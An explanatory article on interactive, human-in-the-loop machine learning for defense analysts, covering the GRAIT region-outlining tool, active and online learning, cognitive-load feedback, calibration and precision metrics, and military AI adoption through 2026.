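# Trust, safety and quality in human-in-the-loop machine learning for defense analysis

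## What interactive machine learning is and why defense analysts want it

In interactive machine learning, a person repeatedly checks and corrects a model's output through an interface, and the model learns from the corrections. Fails and Olsen published a paper under that name in 2003, and researchers have since built such tools for biologists, translators and mapmakers. Defense and intelligence organizations want them because they collect more imagery, video and text than their staff can study, and because someone has to answer for the conclusions. Michael, Acklin and Scheuerman of the US Naval Research Laboratory made the case for defense use in *On Interactive Machine Learning and the Potential of Cognitive Feedback* (2020). Their intended user is an analyst, a subject-matter expert who is answerable for the analysis but need not know machine learning.

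### Three analyst tasks

Mapmakers digitize satellite images by clicking points along a shoreline or the edge of a forest until the points close into a shape. The shapes go into maps, land surveys and climate studies. *A diagram that compares hand-digitization versus human-in-the-loop image segmentation*, from the US Geological Survey (USGS), shows this manual method beside an assisted one, using one Landsat 8 satellite image from February 2015. In the manual method, a person draws complete polygons, and software converts them into a map of labeled pixels. The assisted method needs only a few marks, or "doodles", from the person, and a program named Doodler labels the rest of the image.

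Fully automatic digitizing programs also exist, but Michael and colleagues report that few people use them. They suggest this is probably because such a program outlines the whole region at once, and correcting a bad outline can take longer than starting from scratch. *A General Framework for Human-Machine Digitization of Geographic Regions* (2019), an earlier paper by Michael and other co-authors, presents an alternative called GRAIT. This software proposes a few points at a time, and the analyst drags the wrong ones into place. With no earlier training data, GRAIT placed 84% of the points correctly across four sets of four images.

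Annotating video means marking what happens in which frames, so that other people can search for an event or count how often it occurs. The 2020 paper uses the example of JAABA, a program in which a researcher studying animal behavior labels a frame with any word, such as "jump". The model then looks for the same behavior in the rest of the video and in a database of other videos, and displays its confidence in each case so the researcher can see where another label would help most.

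Translation is the third kind of work. González-Rubio and Casacuberta (2014) built a system that drafts a translation of a sentence. The translator corrects the first wrong letter, and the system redrafts the sentence to fit the correction. Michael and colleagues report that it produced twice as much translation quality per user interaction as non-interactive methods. Sorting incoming reports by topic or urgency is a similar task, but the output is a category instead of a translation.

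### The four components

A model here is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. It turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as an outline. Training means setting those numbers using examples, called the training data. Each example usually has a label, which is the answer a person has given for it, such as "this pixel is water" or "this frame shows a jump".

Michael and colleagues divide any interactive system into four components. The data are the images, reports or tracks of moving objects that the analyst works on. The model estimates the answer. The interface, which they assume to be ordinary software with a keyboard and mouse, presents a manageable number of the model's answers at once. The analyst, whom they call the last but most important component, confirms or changes those answers. Dudley and Kristensson gave nearly the same list in a 2018 review: users, model,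 data and interface. *Evolving machine learning workflows through interactive AutoML* (2024), which adopts their list, points out that every machine-learning system has data and a model, so the user and the interface distinguish interactive systems from the rest.

The model gives the analyst a suggestion, and the analyst's change to it is a correction. A correction fixes the current map or translation and may also become training data for the next suggestion. *VILOD* (2025), which presents an image-labeling tool, describes a cycle of input, updated results and further feedback that continues until the user is satisfied.

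In the conventional approach, which the 2020 paper calls automatic machine learning, engineers assemble a large, carefully curated dataset, train a model on it, measure the model's accuracy and hand over the result. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) observes that subject experts have little control over this process beyond preparing the data. But giving them more control carries a risk, according to the same overview, because feedback from a user who does not understand what the model has learned can waste effort and make the model worse.

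### The 2020 case for keeping an analyst involved

Michael and colleagues give three reasons for having an analyst in the loop: quality control, accountability, and expertise that AI does not readily replicate. They do not elaborate, so the examples here are not theirs. An analyst can catch a wrong outline before it reaches a map. A commander who acts on a report can ask a named person to explain it. An analyst who has watched one coastline for years may recognize the effects of a drought where a model detects only an unfamiliar edge.

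None of that requires the model to learn while the analyst uses it, but the paper gives separate arguments for this. One is that labeled data is scarce. Large models need a lot of it, and *A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes new tasks appearing faster than anyone can label examples for them. The shortage is worse in defense, according to the 2020 paper, because defense lacks crowdsourced labels and its sensor platforms keep changing. An interactive tool can start with few or no labeled examples and gather them as the analyst works.

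Another argument for interactive machine learning is that missions change. A model trained on the lakes of one region may do badly in the next, and an analyst with a deadline cannot wait for engineers to collect a new dataset. The paper also cites the scarcity of computing power in the field; most interactive tools run on a desktop computer.

The scarcity of labels is probably a weaker argument for interactive machine learning now than it was in 2020, because developers can start with a model that has already learned general patterns from a huge body of data and adapt it with far fewer examples. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this approach has succeeded but argue that a precise, usable model often still needs labels from the specific task. The argument that missions change has weakened less, since general training cannot include images from a sensor that has not yet been used or of a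 place that nobody has yet photographed.

Michael and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks of interactive machine learning. Developers must build each interface around one workflow, which takes much more effort than reusing a general-purpose model. Interactive tools lagged behind large models in speed and in the volume of data they could handle. They may also be more prone to overfitting, which means learning features of past examples that do not hold for new ones.

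### The prerequisite claim

Michael and colleagues write that many defense applications were making "a very slow transition" to machine learning. They suggest that this may be due in large part to a lack of trust, usability and productivity, especially when the mission changes or the model meets a class of object it has not seen. They also write that in defense, "trust, safety, and quality of ML implementations is a prerequisite for adoption".

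The paper asserts this without testing it. It contains no survey of defense organizations, no comparison of tools the military adopted with tools it dropped, and no experiment. The four earlier works it cites nearby support a weaker claim, that trust, safety and quality cause difficulties in interactive systems. The paper's explanation for slow adoption and its list of prerequisites also have only trust in common. The promised relief for the analyst was still a conjecture at the time, since the paper notes that neither the GRAIT study nor the translation study had measured cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands.

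The US Defense Department's 2022 strategy for responsible AI also holds that trust and accuracy overcome hesitancy and so speed adoption, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. Trust was still a research aim for the Army in 2024, when *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) proposed interactive tools for planning operations. But agreement among people who build and buy these systems is weak evidence about what makes organizations adopt them.

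The word "prerequisite" can be read as a prediction that defense organizations will not adopt a tool that lacks even one of the three, or as a standard that they should not. If they adopted such a tool anyway, that would disprove the prediction but not the standard.

### Keeping quality, trust and safety apart

People often confuse quality, trust and safety. Quality is a property of the output, such as how often the outline follows the real shoreline or how well the translation preserves the meaning. Trust is the user's willingness to rely on the tool, and it can be higher or lower than the tool deserves. Safety is a limit on harm, so it depends on what happens after the tool or its user makes a mistake.

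A tool that outlines flooded roads for a team planning supply routes can have any two of trust, safety and quality without the third. If it is accurate and the analysts rely on it, but its maps go straight to the drivers, it is unsafe, because one rare miss can send a truck into deep water. If a second person checks every map before release, but the analysts remember a bad early version and draw everything by hand, the tool has quality and safety but not trust. If the analysts gladly accept the suggestions even though a third of the outlines are wrong, the tool has trust and safety but not quality, because the second person still stops the bad maps but the maps arrive late and full of repairs.

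The example also suggests why fixing one condition may do nothing for another. More accurate outlines would not have helped the analysts who had stopped looking at them, and an easier-to-use interface would not have kept the truck out of the water.

### Supervising a machine's decision, or getting help with one's own

"Human in the loop" usually means that a person must review, correct or approve a machine's output as part of its normal operation. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, argue that the phrase covers two situations, which differ in who makes the decision, and that designers should separate them.

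Their example of a human in the loop, in this narrower sense, is a service that recommends videos. A person may flag an unsuitable video, and the system takes this into account but still decides what to show. Their example of AI in the loop is a physician who prescribes oral steroids for the knee pain of a patient with diabetes. The software warns that steroids are risky for people with diabetes. The physician may keep the prescription because the pain is acute, or may have been unaware of the diabetes and change it. Either way, the physician decides, and could have treated the patient without the software.

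What evaluators should measure depends on whether the machine or a person makes the decision. Accuracy is a useful measure of a system that makes its own decisions. For a system that assists a person, Natarajan and colleagues want evaluators to look at the outcome of the whole arrangement, such as the patient's health, because a physician may misread an accurate warning. Trust also raises different problems in the two cases. When people advise a machine that decides, the designer has to ask whether they are credible, because a hostile adviser could feed it bad corrections. Software that assists a human decision-maker has to be transparent enough for users to judge it, and they may trust it merely because it agrees with them.

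Interactive tools for analysts can combine automation with human control. Natarajan and colleagues, citing the 2020 paper, discuss interactive machine learning as a move toward shared control. They add that a narrow, well-defined subtask often suits automation under supervision, while the larger task around it needs a person in charge. GRAIT fits this description, since the software places each point under the analyst's supervision, but the finished map is the analyst's own work. With such a tool, the analyst has to decide how far to trust the model's suggestions, and whoever maintains the model has to decide how far to trust the analyst's corrections.

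### Adoption by late 2026

The US military as a whole is no longer slow to put AI into use. The Defense Department reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to GAO. The best known is Maven, which began in 2017 and detects and identifies objects in imagery and video, directing analysts to unusual activity in near real time. Its successor, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines such detections with other intelligence for commanders. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a report from a conference of defense officials (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief credits it with replacing "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

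Maven is broader than interactive machine learning, because it shows analysts machine output whether or not their corrections are used to train a model. The 2020 paper expected developers to build a separate tool for each workflow, but as Maven has grown, the military has moved a long way toward one platform for everyone.

Some of the obstacles from 2020 remain. The department cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centers, and officials told Harper that they want secure computing in the main theaters and in containers near the front. Many Army units are not organized to use more data, according to the headline of *The Army wants its units to use more data* (Myers, 2026). The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, has moved away from the idea that analysts can leave machine learning to others. *Geospatial-intelligence agency aims for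 more AI resources in 2025* (Albon, 2025) reports that the agency listed trust and expertise in AI among its workforce priorities. It now looks for recruits with AI skills and retrains existing staff, according to *Want to join NGA?* (Novelly, 2026).

Results have varied with the task. Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence, said in November 2026 that automated target recognition had "really earned its place" and had taken a huge burden off analysts, but that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today" (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today*). His assessments match the distinction between a narrow subtask that a person can supervise and a wider judgment that a person has to make.

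The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, was the largest test so far. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. By the Pentagon's count, US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed, but the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, thought leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

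An internal Pentagon investigation attributed a strike on a school in Minab to outdated intelligence, satellite images that had not been updated in time, and excessive trust in AI, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026). The strike killed more than 150 people, including 123 children. The outdated intelligence and images would also have misled an analyst working without AI, while the excessive trust is an example of what psychologists call automation bias. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the first American experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm.

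The prerequisite claim therefore looks doubtful as a prediction. The number of Maven users doubled within months, in wartime and partly because senior officials pushed the system out to every command. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized positions as of February. An organization can evidently order a tool into use before anyone has established that it is safe or that its users trust it to the right degree. The claim still holds as a standard, and Minab is a strong argument for it.

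## How a tool learns from an analyst's corrections

Interactive tools for maps, video and translation learn through much the same cycle. The system selects some data, the model makes suggestions, the analyst confirms or corrects them, and the model updates before suggesting more. GRAIT, the Naval Research Laboratory's tool for outlining regions on images, is a good example to follow in detail because its developers have published how it works, how well it did and one case in which it went wrong.

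### One cycle

Michael and colleagues describe a system in which the data may be stored in a database or arrive as a stream. If it is in a database, the system can pick the items that would be most useful to label next. The model suggests a label for each item, and the analyst checks all of them and corrects the wrong ones. As soon as the analyst finishes the batch, the model trains on the results, and the cycle starts again. When the analyst goes off duty, the software can train more thoroughly on everything labeled so far, so that a better model is ready for the next shift.

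The model learns from confirmations as well as corrections. In GRAIT, an analyst confirms a suggested point by leaving it alone, and the software then treats that point as correct. This saves a click, but any error the analyst misses enters the training data with the same weight as a careful correction.

Wu and colleagues describe the general idea as selecting a few examples the model cannot recognize, labeling them and training the model on them. This aims to learn as much as possible from the data at the lowest cost, so the choice of examples matters a great deal.

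### Choosing examples: active learning

Active learning means letting the model choose which examples a person should label, usually those it is least sure of. One standard rule goes by the name of least-confidence sampling:

next example = the x in D with the largest value of 1 − P(ŷ | x)

Here D is the pool of unlabeled examples and x is any one of them. The label ŷ is the one to which the model assigns the highest probability for x, and P(ŷ | x) is that probability. The model's uncertainty about x is 1 − P(ŷ | x).

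Suppose a model sorts pixels into water and land. It gives its most likely label a probability of 0.95 for one pixel, 0.70 for another and 0.52 for a third. Subtracting each probability from 1 gives uncertainties of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.48, so the system shows the analyst the third pixel. A label for the first pixel would probably change the model very little.

This rule does not catch errors that a model makes with high confidence. Researchers at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, point out that a model can request labels only for cases it already rates as uncertain, and that it lacks the expert's knowledge of the subject. Letting the expert choose the examples uses that knowledge, but it is slow and hard to scale.

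The example that would teach the model most may not be the one the analyst needs next. *An Interactive Machine Learning Approach to 3D Geographical Region Annotation* (Studer, Dennis and Michael, 2022) extends GRAIT to images that come with elevation data. After an analyst has outlined one dune or mountain, the software searches the image for another, starting where the model's confidence is highest. This is the opposite of least-confidence sampling, and it makes sense for an analyst who wants to finish a map. GRAIT also uses uncertainty to decide how many suggestions to show at once.

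### Updating the model: online learning

Online learning means updating a model after each new example or small batch instead of retraining it from the start. For a model made of adjustable numbers, the standard update is:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ; xₜ, yₜ)

θₜ stands for the model's adjustable numbers before the update, and θₜ₊₁ for the same numbers after it. The example is xₜ, and yₜ is the analyst's answer for it. L is the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from that answer. The gradient, ∇L, tells how steeply the loss rises as each number increases, so subtracting it moves the numbers in a direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step.

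In the simplest case, the model multiplies its input by one adjustable number, currently 0.8. For an input of 1 the output is 0.8, but the analyst corrects it to 0. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the adjustable number falls to 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.72. With a higher learning rate, the model would adapt faster, but a mistaken correction would also do more damage.

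GRAIT uses a simpler method called k-nearest neighbors. It stores each labeled pixel as a short list of measurements, called features, such as the amounts of red, green and blue. To classify a new pixel, it uses the labels of the stored pixels with the most similar measurements. It learns by adding pixels to the store, so a correction affects similar pixels right away, with no separate training run. However, searches slow down as the store grows, and old examples keep influencing the results after conditions have changed.

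### How GRAIT outlines a region

Studer and colleagues explain how the tool places a vertex, or corner point, of an outline. The outline begins as a triangle. When the user picks an edge to refine, the software draws a search line perpendicular to it, extending both inside and outside the shape. The model classifies every pixel on that line as inside or outside the region, and the tool then applies a placement rule to find the boundary.

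The user can choose among several rules for placing a vertex. One places it where the classification changes most between neighboring pixels. Another places it at the point that best separates pixels in the region on one side from pixels outside the region on the other. A rule for gradual transitions places it near the middle of a stretch of pixels that the model can barely classify.

The analyst accepts the vertex or drags it to the right place. Either way, the software gets a label for every pixel on the search line, because pixels on one side of the vertex belong to the region and those on the other side do not. A single vertex can supply many labeled examples, which helps explain how GRAIT can start with no training data.

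The software also calculates how uncertain it is about each pixel:

U(p) = 1 − |Σ sₖ| / K, where sₖ = (2Cₖ − 1) / (1 + Δₖ)ⁿ

U(p) is the uncertainty about a new pixel p, and K is the number of stored neighbors that the software uses. Σ means adding up sₖ over those neighbors, and the vertical bars mean dropping any minus sign from the total. Cₖ is 1 if neighbor k belongs to the region and 0 if not, so 2Cₖ − 1 is either +1 or −1. Δₖ is the distance between the measurements of p and those of neighbor k, and n is the number of measurements per pixel.

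With three neighbors and four measurements, if all three neighbors are water and match the new pixel exactly, each contributes 1 and the uncertainty is 0. If one is land instead, the total falls to 1 and the uncertainty rises to about 0.67. If all three are water but lie at a distance of 0.5, each contributes only about 0.2 and the uncertainty is about 0.8. The uncertainty is therefore high when the neighbors disagree or when the new pixel is unlike anything in the store.

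GRAIT uses this uncertainty to estimate the probability that a vertex is wrong, and it limits each round to about two expected errors. A round could contain 12 vertices if each had a 16% chance of being wrong, but only five if each had a 40% chance.

GRAIT's accuracy of 84% is good for a model that had to learn during the work. But the figure comes from only 16 images, and it is based on vertices rather than the analyst's time or effort. The developers also kept the limit at two expected errors throughout, so they did not test whether analysts would do better with a limit of one or five.

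### The Johnson Lake case

One of the study's sites was Johnson Lake in Washington State. The shoreline is in roughly the same place in the first three images but has receded in the fourth. Michael and colleagues report that an analyst could see the new shoreline clearly, but the model misplaced it because it had overfitted to location, relying on where the shoreline had been in the earlier images.

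The uncertainty estimate was also too low, probably because the formula gives a low value whenever a pixel closely resembles stored pixels that agree with one another. Three images of the same shoreline supply many such pixels, all of them out of date. The formula measures agreement with past examples, which is a good guide to accuracy only while the scene stays the same.

In the paper's hypothetical example, the software offers an analyst ten vertices in one round, and eight are wrong. The limit is two expected errors, so a round of ten implies an estimated error rate of about 20%, when the true rate is 80%. With an accurate estimate, the software would have offered only two or three vertices.

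### When help becomes a burden

Michael and colleagues write that correcting those eight vertices would take longer than drawing the outline by hand. They give no timings, but some illustrative ones show how the balance shifts. Suppose it takes 2 seconds to draw a vertex by hand, 0.5 seconds to check a suggested one and 2.5 seconds more to correct it if it is wrong. Ten vertices then take 20 seconds by hand. With the tool, the time depends on the number of errors:

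| Wrong suggestions out of ten | Checking | Correcting | Total with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 seconds | 0 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 2 | 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 6 | 5 seconds | 15 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 8 | 5 seconds | 20 seconds | 25 seconds |

With two errors in ten vertices, the tool halves the time needed to draw them by hand. With six errors it saves no time, and with eight it takes a quarter longer. In general, a tool stops saving time when its error rate reaches (h − c) / r, where h is the time to draw a vertex by hand, c is the time to check one, and r is the extra time to correct one. Here that rate is (2 − 0.5) / 2.5, or 60%.

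The break-even error rate falls as checks take longer. If the shoreline is faint and each check takes 1 second instead of 0.5, it drops to 40%. An analyst can check faster by being less careful, but then more errors will get through.

How much time a tool can save also depends on what the analyst would otherwise have to draw. *GRASP* (2025), which presents a system for finding regions in satellite images, timed ten computer science students. Those who drew detailed polygons took about 30 seconds per image, and those who marked only boxes and points took about 3 seconds. An analyst who needs only a box has little time to save, so even an accurate suggestion may not be worth checking.

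A bad round can still save time overall if the model learns from it. In the illustration, the round with eight errors adds 5 seconds to the analyst's work, and each later round with only two errors saves 10. But the analyst cannot know in advance whether the next round will be better. Michael and colleagues consider having the software adjust its uncertainty based on the number of corrections, but object that the analyst would first have to make too many. They expect an overwhelmed analyst to abandon the tool.

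This calculation is less favorable to fully automatic programs, because they present all their errors at once, but some have become good enough since 2020. *DIGMAPPER* (Duan, Gerlek and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that extracts shapes, lines and points from geologic maps. The system was highly accurate on more than 100 annotated maps, and the US Geological Survey has put it into use. Printed maps are probably easier than shorelines, since they have drawn boundaries and standard symbols and do not change with the weather.

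### Later work on GRAIT

GRAIT's developers kept working on the tool after 2020. Irving, Michael and Palmsten obtained a patent for the Navy, *Human-Assisted Machine Learning Through Geometric Manipulation and Refinement* (2021). The 3D version followed in 2022. Two later projects directly address the problems that Johnson Lake exposed.

Bishof, Scheuerman and Michael (2023, *Closed-Loop Uncertainty*) tried to use the analyst's corrections to make the uncertainty estimate more accurate. As a simple substitute for map work, they had a person mark the point where a curve falling from high to low becomes low. The model guesses where the mark will be and estimates the probability that its guess is close enough. They collected 30 runs, each with 35 curves in five phases. During each run, the curve's shape changed and then noise appeared.

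The ordinary estimate came from the data alone. The new method raised or lowered that estimate after comparing the model's recent confidence with how often the person had corrected it. Q-learning, which keeps a running score of how well each possible action has worked, set the size of the adjustment.

Bishof and colleagues report an average improvement of about 45% in their score, which is 1 minus the average gap between the stated probability and the actual accuracy. Averaged over the ten tolerance levels they tested, that gap shrank from about 50 percentage points to about 29. This is a large improvement, but an estimate off by 29 points is still a poor basis for deciding how many suggestions an analyst can handle.

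The new method was also worse than the ordinary one on the first curve after each of the two biggest changes, because it needed corrected errors before it could adjust. An analyst who opens the fourth image of Johnson Lake is in the same position. The ordinary estimate did better then largely because it was already too low, so it happened to be closer when accuracy fell. Most of the new method's improvement therefore came from making an underconfident model more confident, whereas the Johnson Lake model was overconfident. The experiment supports using corrections to recover from a context shift, but this method gives no warning of one.

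In a Navy patent application, *Method and System for Optimization of a Human-Machine Team for Geographic Region Digitization*, Dennis and Michael (2024) dealt with outdated examples. They used 50 images of the coast at Duck, North Carolina, taken from January 1 to 20, 2016, when the weather was changeable. The task was to trace the shoreline and the outer edge of the surf. Several analysts had already marked both, so the researchers could simulate corrections by moving each misplaced vertex to its known position.

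When the model kept all its examples, it placed 64.8% of vertices correctly. Clearing its memory every five images raised this to 71.4%. The best single method reached 74.0% by rebuilding the set of image features every 25 images, choosing those that gave the most accurate vertex placement. Switching between several such models according to their recent performance gave the highest figure, 77.0%.

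More than half of the total gain thus came from discarding old examples. Bishof and colleagues similarly found that their model placed its marks best when it trained on only the six most recent curves. The figure of 77.0% is probably optimistic, because it depends on how many recent placements the software considers when it switches models, and Dennis and Michael concede that the best number is hard to predict. No analyst took part in the simulated rounds, so the test does not show how much time the better models would save.

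Even the best of these figures is below the original 84%, but the two tests are not directly comparable because the coastal test used more images and included surf, whose edge is often blurred. The coastal results still suggest that 84% is not a safe forecast for longer jobs in changing conditions.

### One central model or many local ones

Michael and colleagues note that an organization can deploy the model centrally, where it combines the work of many analysts, or locally, where it adapts to one. They do not compare the two options, but each has fairly clear advantages.

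A central model learns from every analyst's corrections, so it has more examples, and a new analyst benefits from what it has already learned. It also passes on one analyst's mistakes to everyone, so it is more important that someone approves its updates. A local model confines a mistake to one desk and can adapt to the region or sensor its analyst works with. But it may learn that analyst's bad habits along with the expertise, and colleagues are less likely to notice.

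The choice should also depend on how closely analysts agree. Dennis and Michael set their tolerance for a correct vertex by how much several analysts' own markings varied, which gave 2 pixels for the shoreline and 12 for the edge of the surf. Pooling corrections to the shoreline would lose little, but a central model of the surf might learn a compromise that no analyst would have drawn. Bishof and colleagues likewise assumed that each person would be consistent but that different people would prefer different points on the curve.

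### Three ways to measure cognitive load

GRAIT's limit of two errors is meant to protect the analyst from overload, but the software calculates it from images and past corrections alone. An analyst who is tired or on a deadline may find two errors too many. Too few suggestions can also be a problem. According to Michael and colleagues, an analyst waiting for an accurate but overcautious tool loses time and may stop paying attention.

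An analyst with a high cognitive load may supply worse training data, which may then make the model's suggestions worse. Tegen, Davidsson and Persson point out that designers often assume people always give correct feedback. They consider it especially important to drop that assumption when workload is high, for instance when people have to label a stream of data within a time limit.

Michael and colleagues propose three kinds of "cognitive feedback" that would let the software take the analyst's state into account.

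Self-report means asking the analyst. The interface could have one button for "too much" and another for "too little", and the software could adjust its uncertainty estimate and the size of the next round in response. Researchers can also use a standard workload questionnaire, such as NASA-TLX, after a session. Buttons are easy to build, but answering takes some effort, and a single answer doesn't show which part of a complicated task is causing the trouble.

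**Implicit feedback** comes from physiological signals such as pupil size, heart rate, skin conductance and electrical brain activity. It is continuous and does not interrupt the work. Researchers have trained a neural network to classify drone operators' workload from such signals. Each application requires a controlled experiment in which people perform tasks of known difficulty while researchers record the signals and ask how hard the work feels. The signals are also ambiguous, since a widening pupil can indicate overload, attention or a decision.

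**Modeled feedback** uses a simulation of the user instead of measurements. Psychologists have built programs such as ACT-R that imitate how people perceive, remember and act, and researchers have used them to simulate people searching menus or judging suspicious websites. In an interactive tool, such a program could predict when a round will be too demanding, without sensors or questions. However, someone would have to build and check the simulation for each interface, and it would describe a typical analyst rather than the one using the tool.

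*RTMS* (2026), which presents a system that helps students find errors in computer programs, reviews ways to measure mental load and favors eye tracking as a compromise. It rejects self-reports for real-time use because they are biased and come too late, and brain scans because they are impractical during programming. Eye trackers can record pupil size, how long the gaze rests on one spot and how it jumps between spots. Combining these measures gives a more robust estimate than any one of them alone.

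Few tests have been run so far in interactive machine-learning tools. GRAIT's developers had not reported one by 2023, when Bishof and colleagues still wrote that more complex applications would have to consider the analyst's load. *Leveraging implicit gaze-based user feedback for interactive machine learning* (Bhatti, Barz and Sonntag, 2022) considered eye movements as a source of feedback, so that the system could make fewer requests of users. The work closest to the 2020 proposal is a study by Bone, Kapur and Alm of controllability and cognitive load in interactive machine learning. RIT announced it in July 2026 in *Bone, Parth, and Alm publish paper on Cognitive Load in Interactive Machine Learning* (2026).

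In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, people classified images with a system that predicted their trust, rather than their load, in real time and decided when to ask them for help. The people and the system performed better together when the system assessed its own abilities more accurately. This makes modeled feedback more plausible, but an analyst's load often comes from multitasking, which the researchers left for future work.

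### Correcting the model's reasons

At Johnson Lake, the analyst could see why the model was wrong but could correct only the positions of the vertices. Explanatory interactive learning, which Teso and Kersting proposed in 2019, also lets the user correct the model's reasons. The model displays what influenced its answer, and the user marks anything that should not have mattered. The method can turn such a mark into training data by making copies of the example that change the irrelevant part but keep the right answer.

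Michael and colleagues apply the idea to shorelines. The software shows that the shoreline's historic position was very important to its decision. The analyst indicates that position matters less than color, and the software adjusts both its classification and its uncertainty estimate.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could work in a nearest-neighbor model. The model compares a pixel of dry lakebed in a new image with two stored pixels. One, labeled "water", has the same position but a very different color, with differences of 0 in position and 0.8 in color. The other, labeled "land", is farther away but nearly the same color, with differences of 0.9 in position and 0.1 in color. The overall distances are 0.80 and about 0.91, so the water pixel is nearer and the model wrongly labels the lakebed "water". If the analyst's reply halves the weight of position, the distance to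 the land pixel falls to about 0.46 and the label changes to "land".

One remark could therefore save the analyst from dragging many vertices, but a wrong remark could also do more harm than a misplaced vertex. Position is a good clue on a rocky coast where the waterline hardly moves, so an analyst who dismisses it because of one drought may make the model worse elsewhere. The method also requires an accurate explanation of how the model reached its answer, which is fairly easy to produce for a model that compares pixels on a few measurements and much harder for a large neural network.

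### Why the interface is hard to design

Dudley and Kristensson's 2018 review describes learning in interactive systems as co-adaptive, meaning the user and the model keep adjusting to each other. It also concludes that designers had no settled principles for building the interface.

Dudley and Kristensson give several reasons why a tool that learns from corrections is harder to design than ordinary software. People are imprecise and inconsistent, so two corrections of the same shoreline may not match. An action does not always reveal the intention behind it. An analyst who drags a vertex by three pixels may be fixing an error or tidying the line, but the software trains on both in the same way. A model also behaves less predictably than a document or a spreadsheet, since one correction can change suggestions elsewhere on the map. Training has no natural end, so the user has to judge when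 the model is good enough.

Michael and colleagues, citing a short 2016 conference paper on human-centered machine learning by Gillies and colleagues, note that evaluating an interactive system may take its users a lot of time and effort. The break-even calculation above leaves out this time. An analyst who spends ten minutes finding out whether the model can handle a new lake uses up the time saved over 60 rounds with two errors each.

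Bhatti and colleagues warn that too many requests for feedback can annoy users and could reduce their trust in the system. Letting users label data and check a model's performance in the same program can reduce the effort. *TAACKIT* (2024) does this for the recorded tracks of moving objects, which an analyst might sort into pedestrians and cars. Its developers found no other available tool designed to prepare such tracks for machine learning.

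## How the quality of the output is measured

Accuracy, the share of a model's answers that are right, is a misleading measure of quality for much defense work because what the analyst is looking for is rare.

### Rare targets

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 objects in satellite images, and 100 of them are missile launchers. It flags 90 of the launchers, but it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900 objects, which adds 198 false alarms. The detector is right about 90 launchers and 9,702 other objects, so its accuracy is 97.9%, which is lower than the 99% a detector would get by never flagging anything. Only 90 of the 288 alarms the analyst receives are for launchers.

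Two other measures describe this detector better:

precision = true alarms / all alarms = 90 / 288 = 31%

recall = true alarms / all real targets = 90 / 100 = 90%

Precision is the chance that an alarm is right. Recall is the share of the real targets that the alarms cover. Precision depends heavily on how common the target is, even if the detector itself stays the same:

| Launchers among 10,000 objects | True alarms | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision |
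|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 180 | 97.2% | 83% |
| 100 | 90 | 198 | 97.9% | 31% |
| 10 | 9 | 200 | 98.0% | 4% |

As launchers become rarer in the images, a detector's precision falls sharply, even though its accuracy rises slightly. A developer who tests the detector on images with many launchers will therefore report a higher precision than an analyst will get when searching ordinary countryside.

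Developers can trade one measure for the other by changing the threshold, the level of confidence at which the detector raises an alarm. A stricter setting might find only 70 of the 100 launchers but wrongly flag only 20 other objects, for a precision of 78%. An analyst who warns airfields of attacks would probably prefer the looser setting, while one who nominates objects for a strike would probably prefer the stricter one.

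Measuring precision takes little extra work, since the analyst checks the alarms anyway. Measuring recall takes much more, because the ten missed launchers are somewhere among 9,712 objects that the detector did not flag. An analyst who checked 500 of those at random would have a nearly 60% chance of finding none of the ten.

The percentage of pixels labeled correctly can also be misleading when a program draws outlines. If a lake covers 1% of an image, a program that draws no lake labels 99% of the pixels correctly. Mapmakers can instead divide the area inside both the drawn and true outlines by the total area inside either one. If each outline contains 10,000 pixels and they share 8,000, together they cover 12,000, and the score is 67%.

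All of these measures need a held-out test set of examples with known answers that the model never trains on. The analyst's corrections are a poor substitute because the model has usually trained on them already. With active learning, they also come mostly from the cases that are hardest for the model, so they understate its performance on ordinary ones. And when an analyst overlooks a wrong suggestion, it is logged as a success.

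### Confidence that matches results

Many tools display a confidence beside each suggestion. The confidence is calibrated if suggestions marked 80% turn out right about 80% of the time. A common way to measure this is to sort suggestions into groups by stated confidence and average the gaps between confidence and results:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here N is the number of suggestions, n_b is the number of those in group b, and the other two terms are that group's actual accuracy and average stated confidence. Suppose a tool states 90% confidence in 60 suggestions and 60% confidence in another 40. If 48 of the first group are right, their accuracy is 80%, a gap of 10 points. If 24 of the second group are right, their accuracy is 60% and there is no gap. The calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6 points.

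Calibration makes low precision easier to manage. If the launcher detector reports about 31% confidence in its alarms, the analyst knows to expect about two false alarms for each real one, whereas a reported confidence of 90% would mislead the analyst. GRAIT's failure at Johnson Lake was partly a calibration failure, since its error estimate was far too low.

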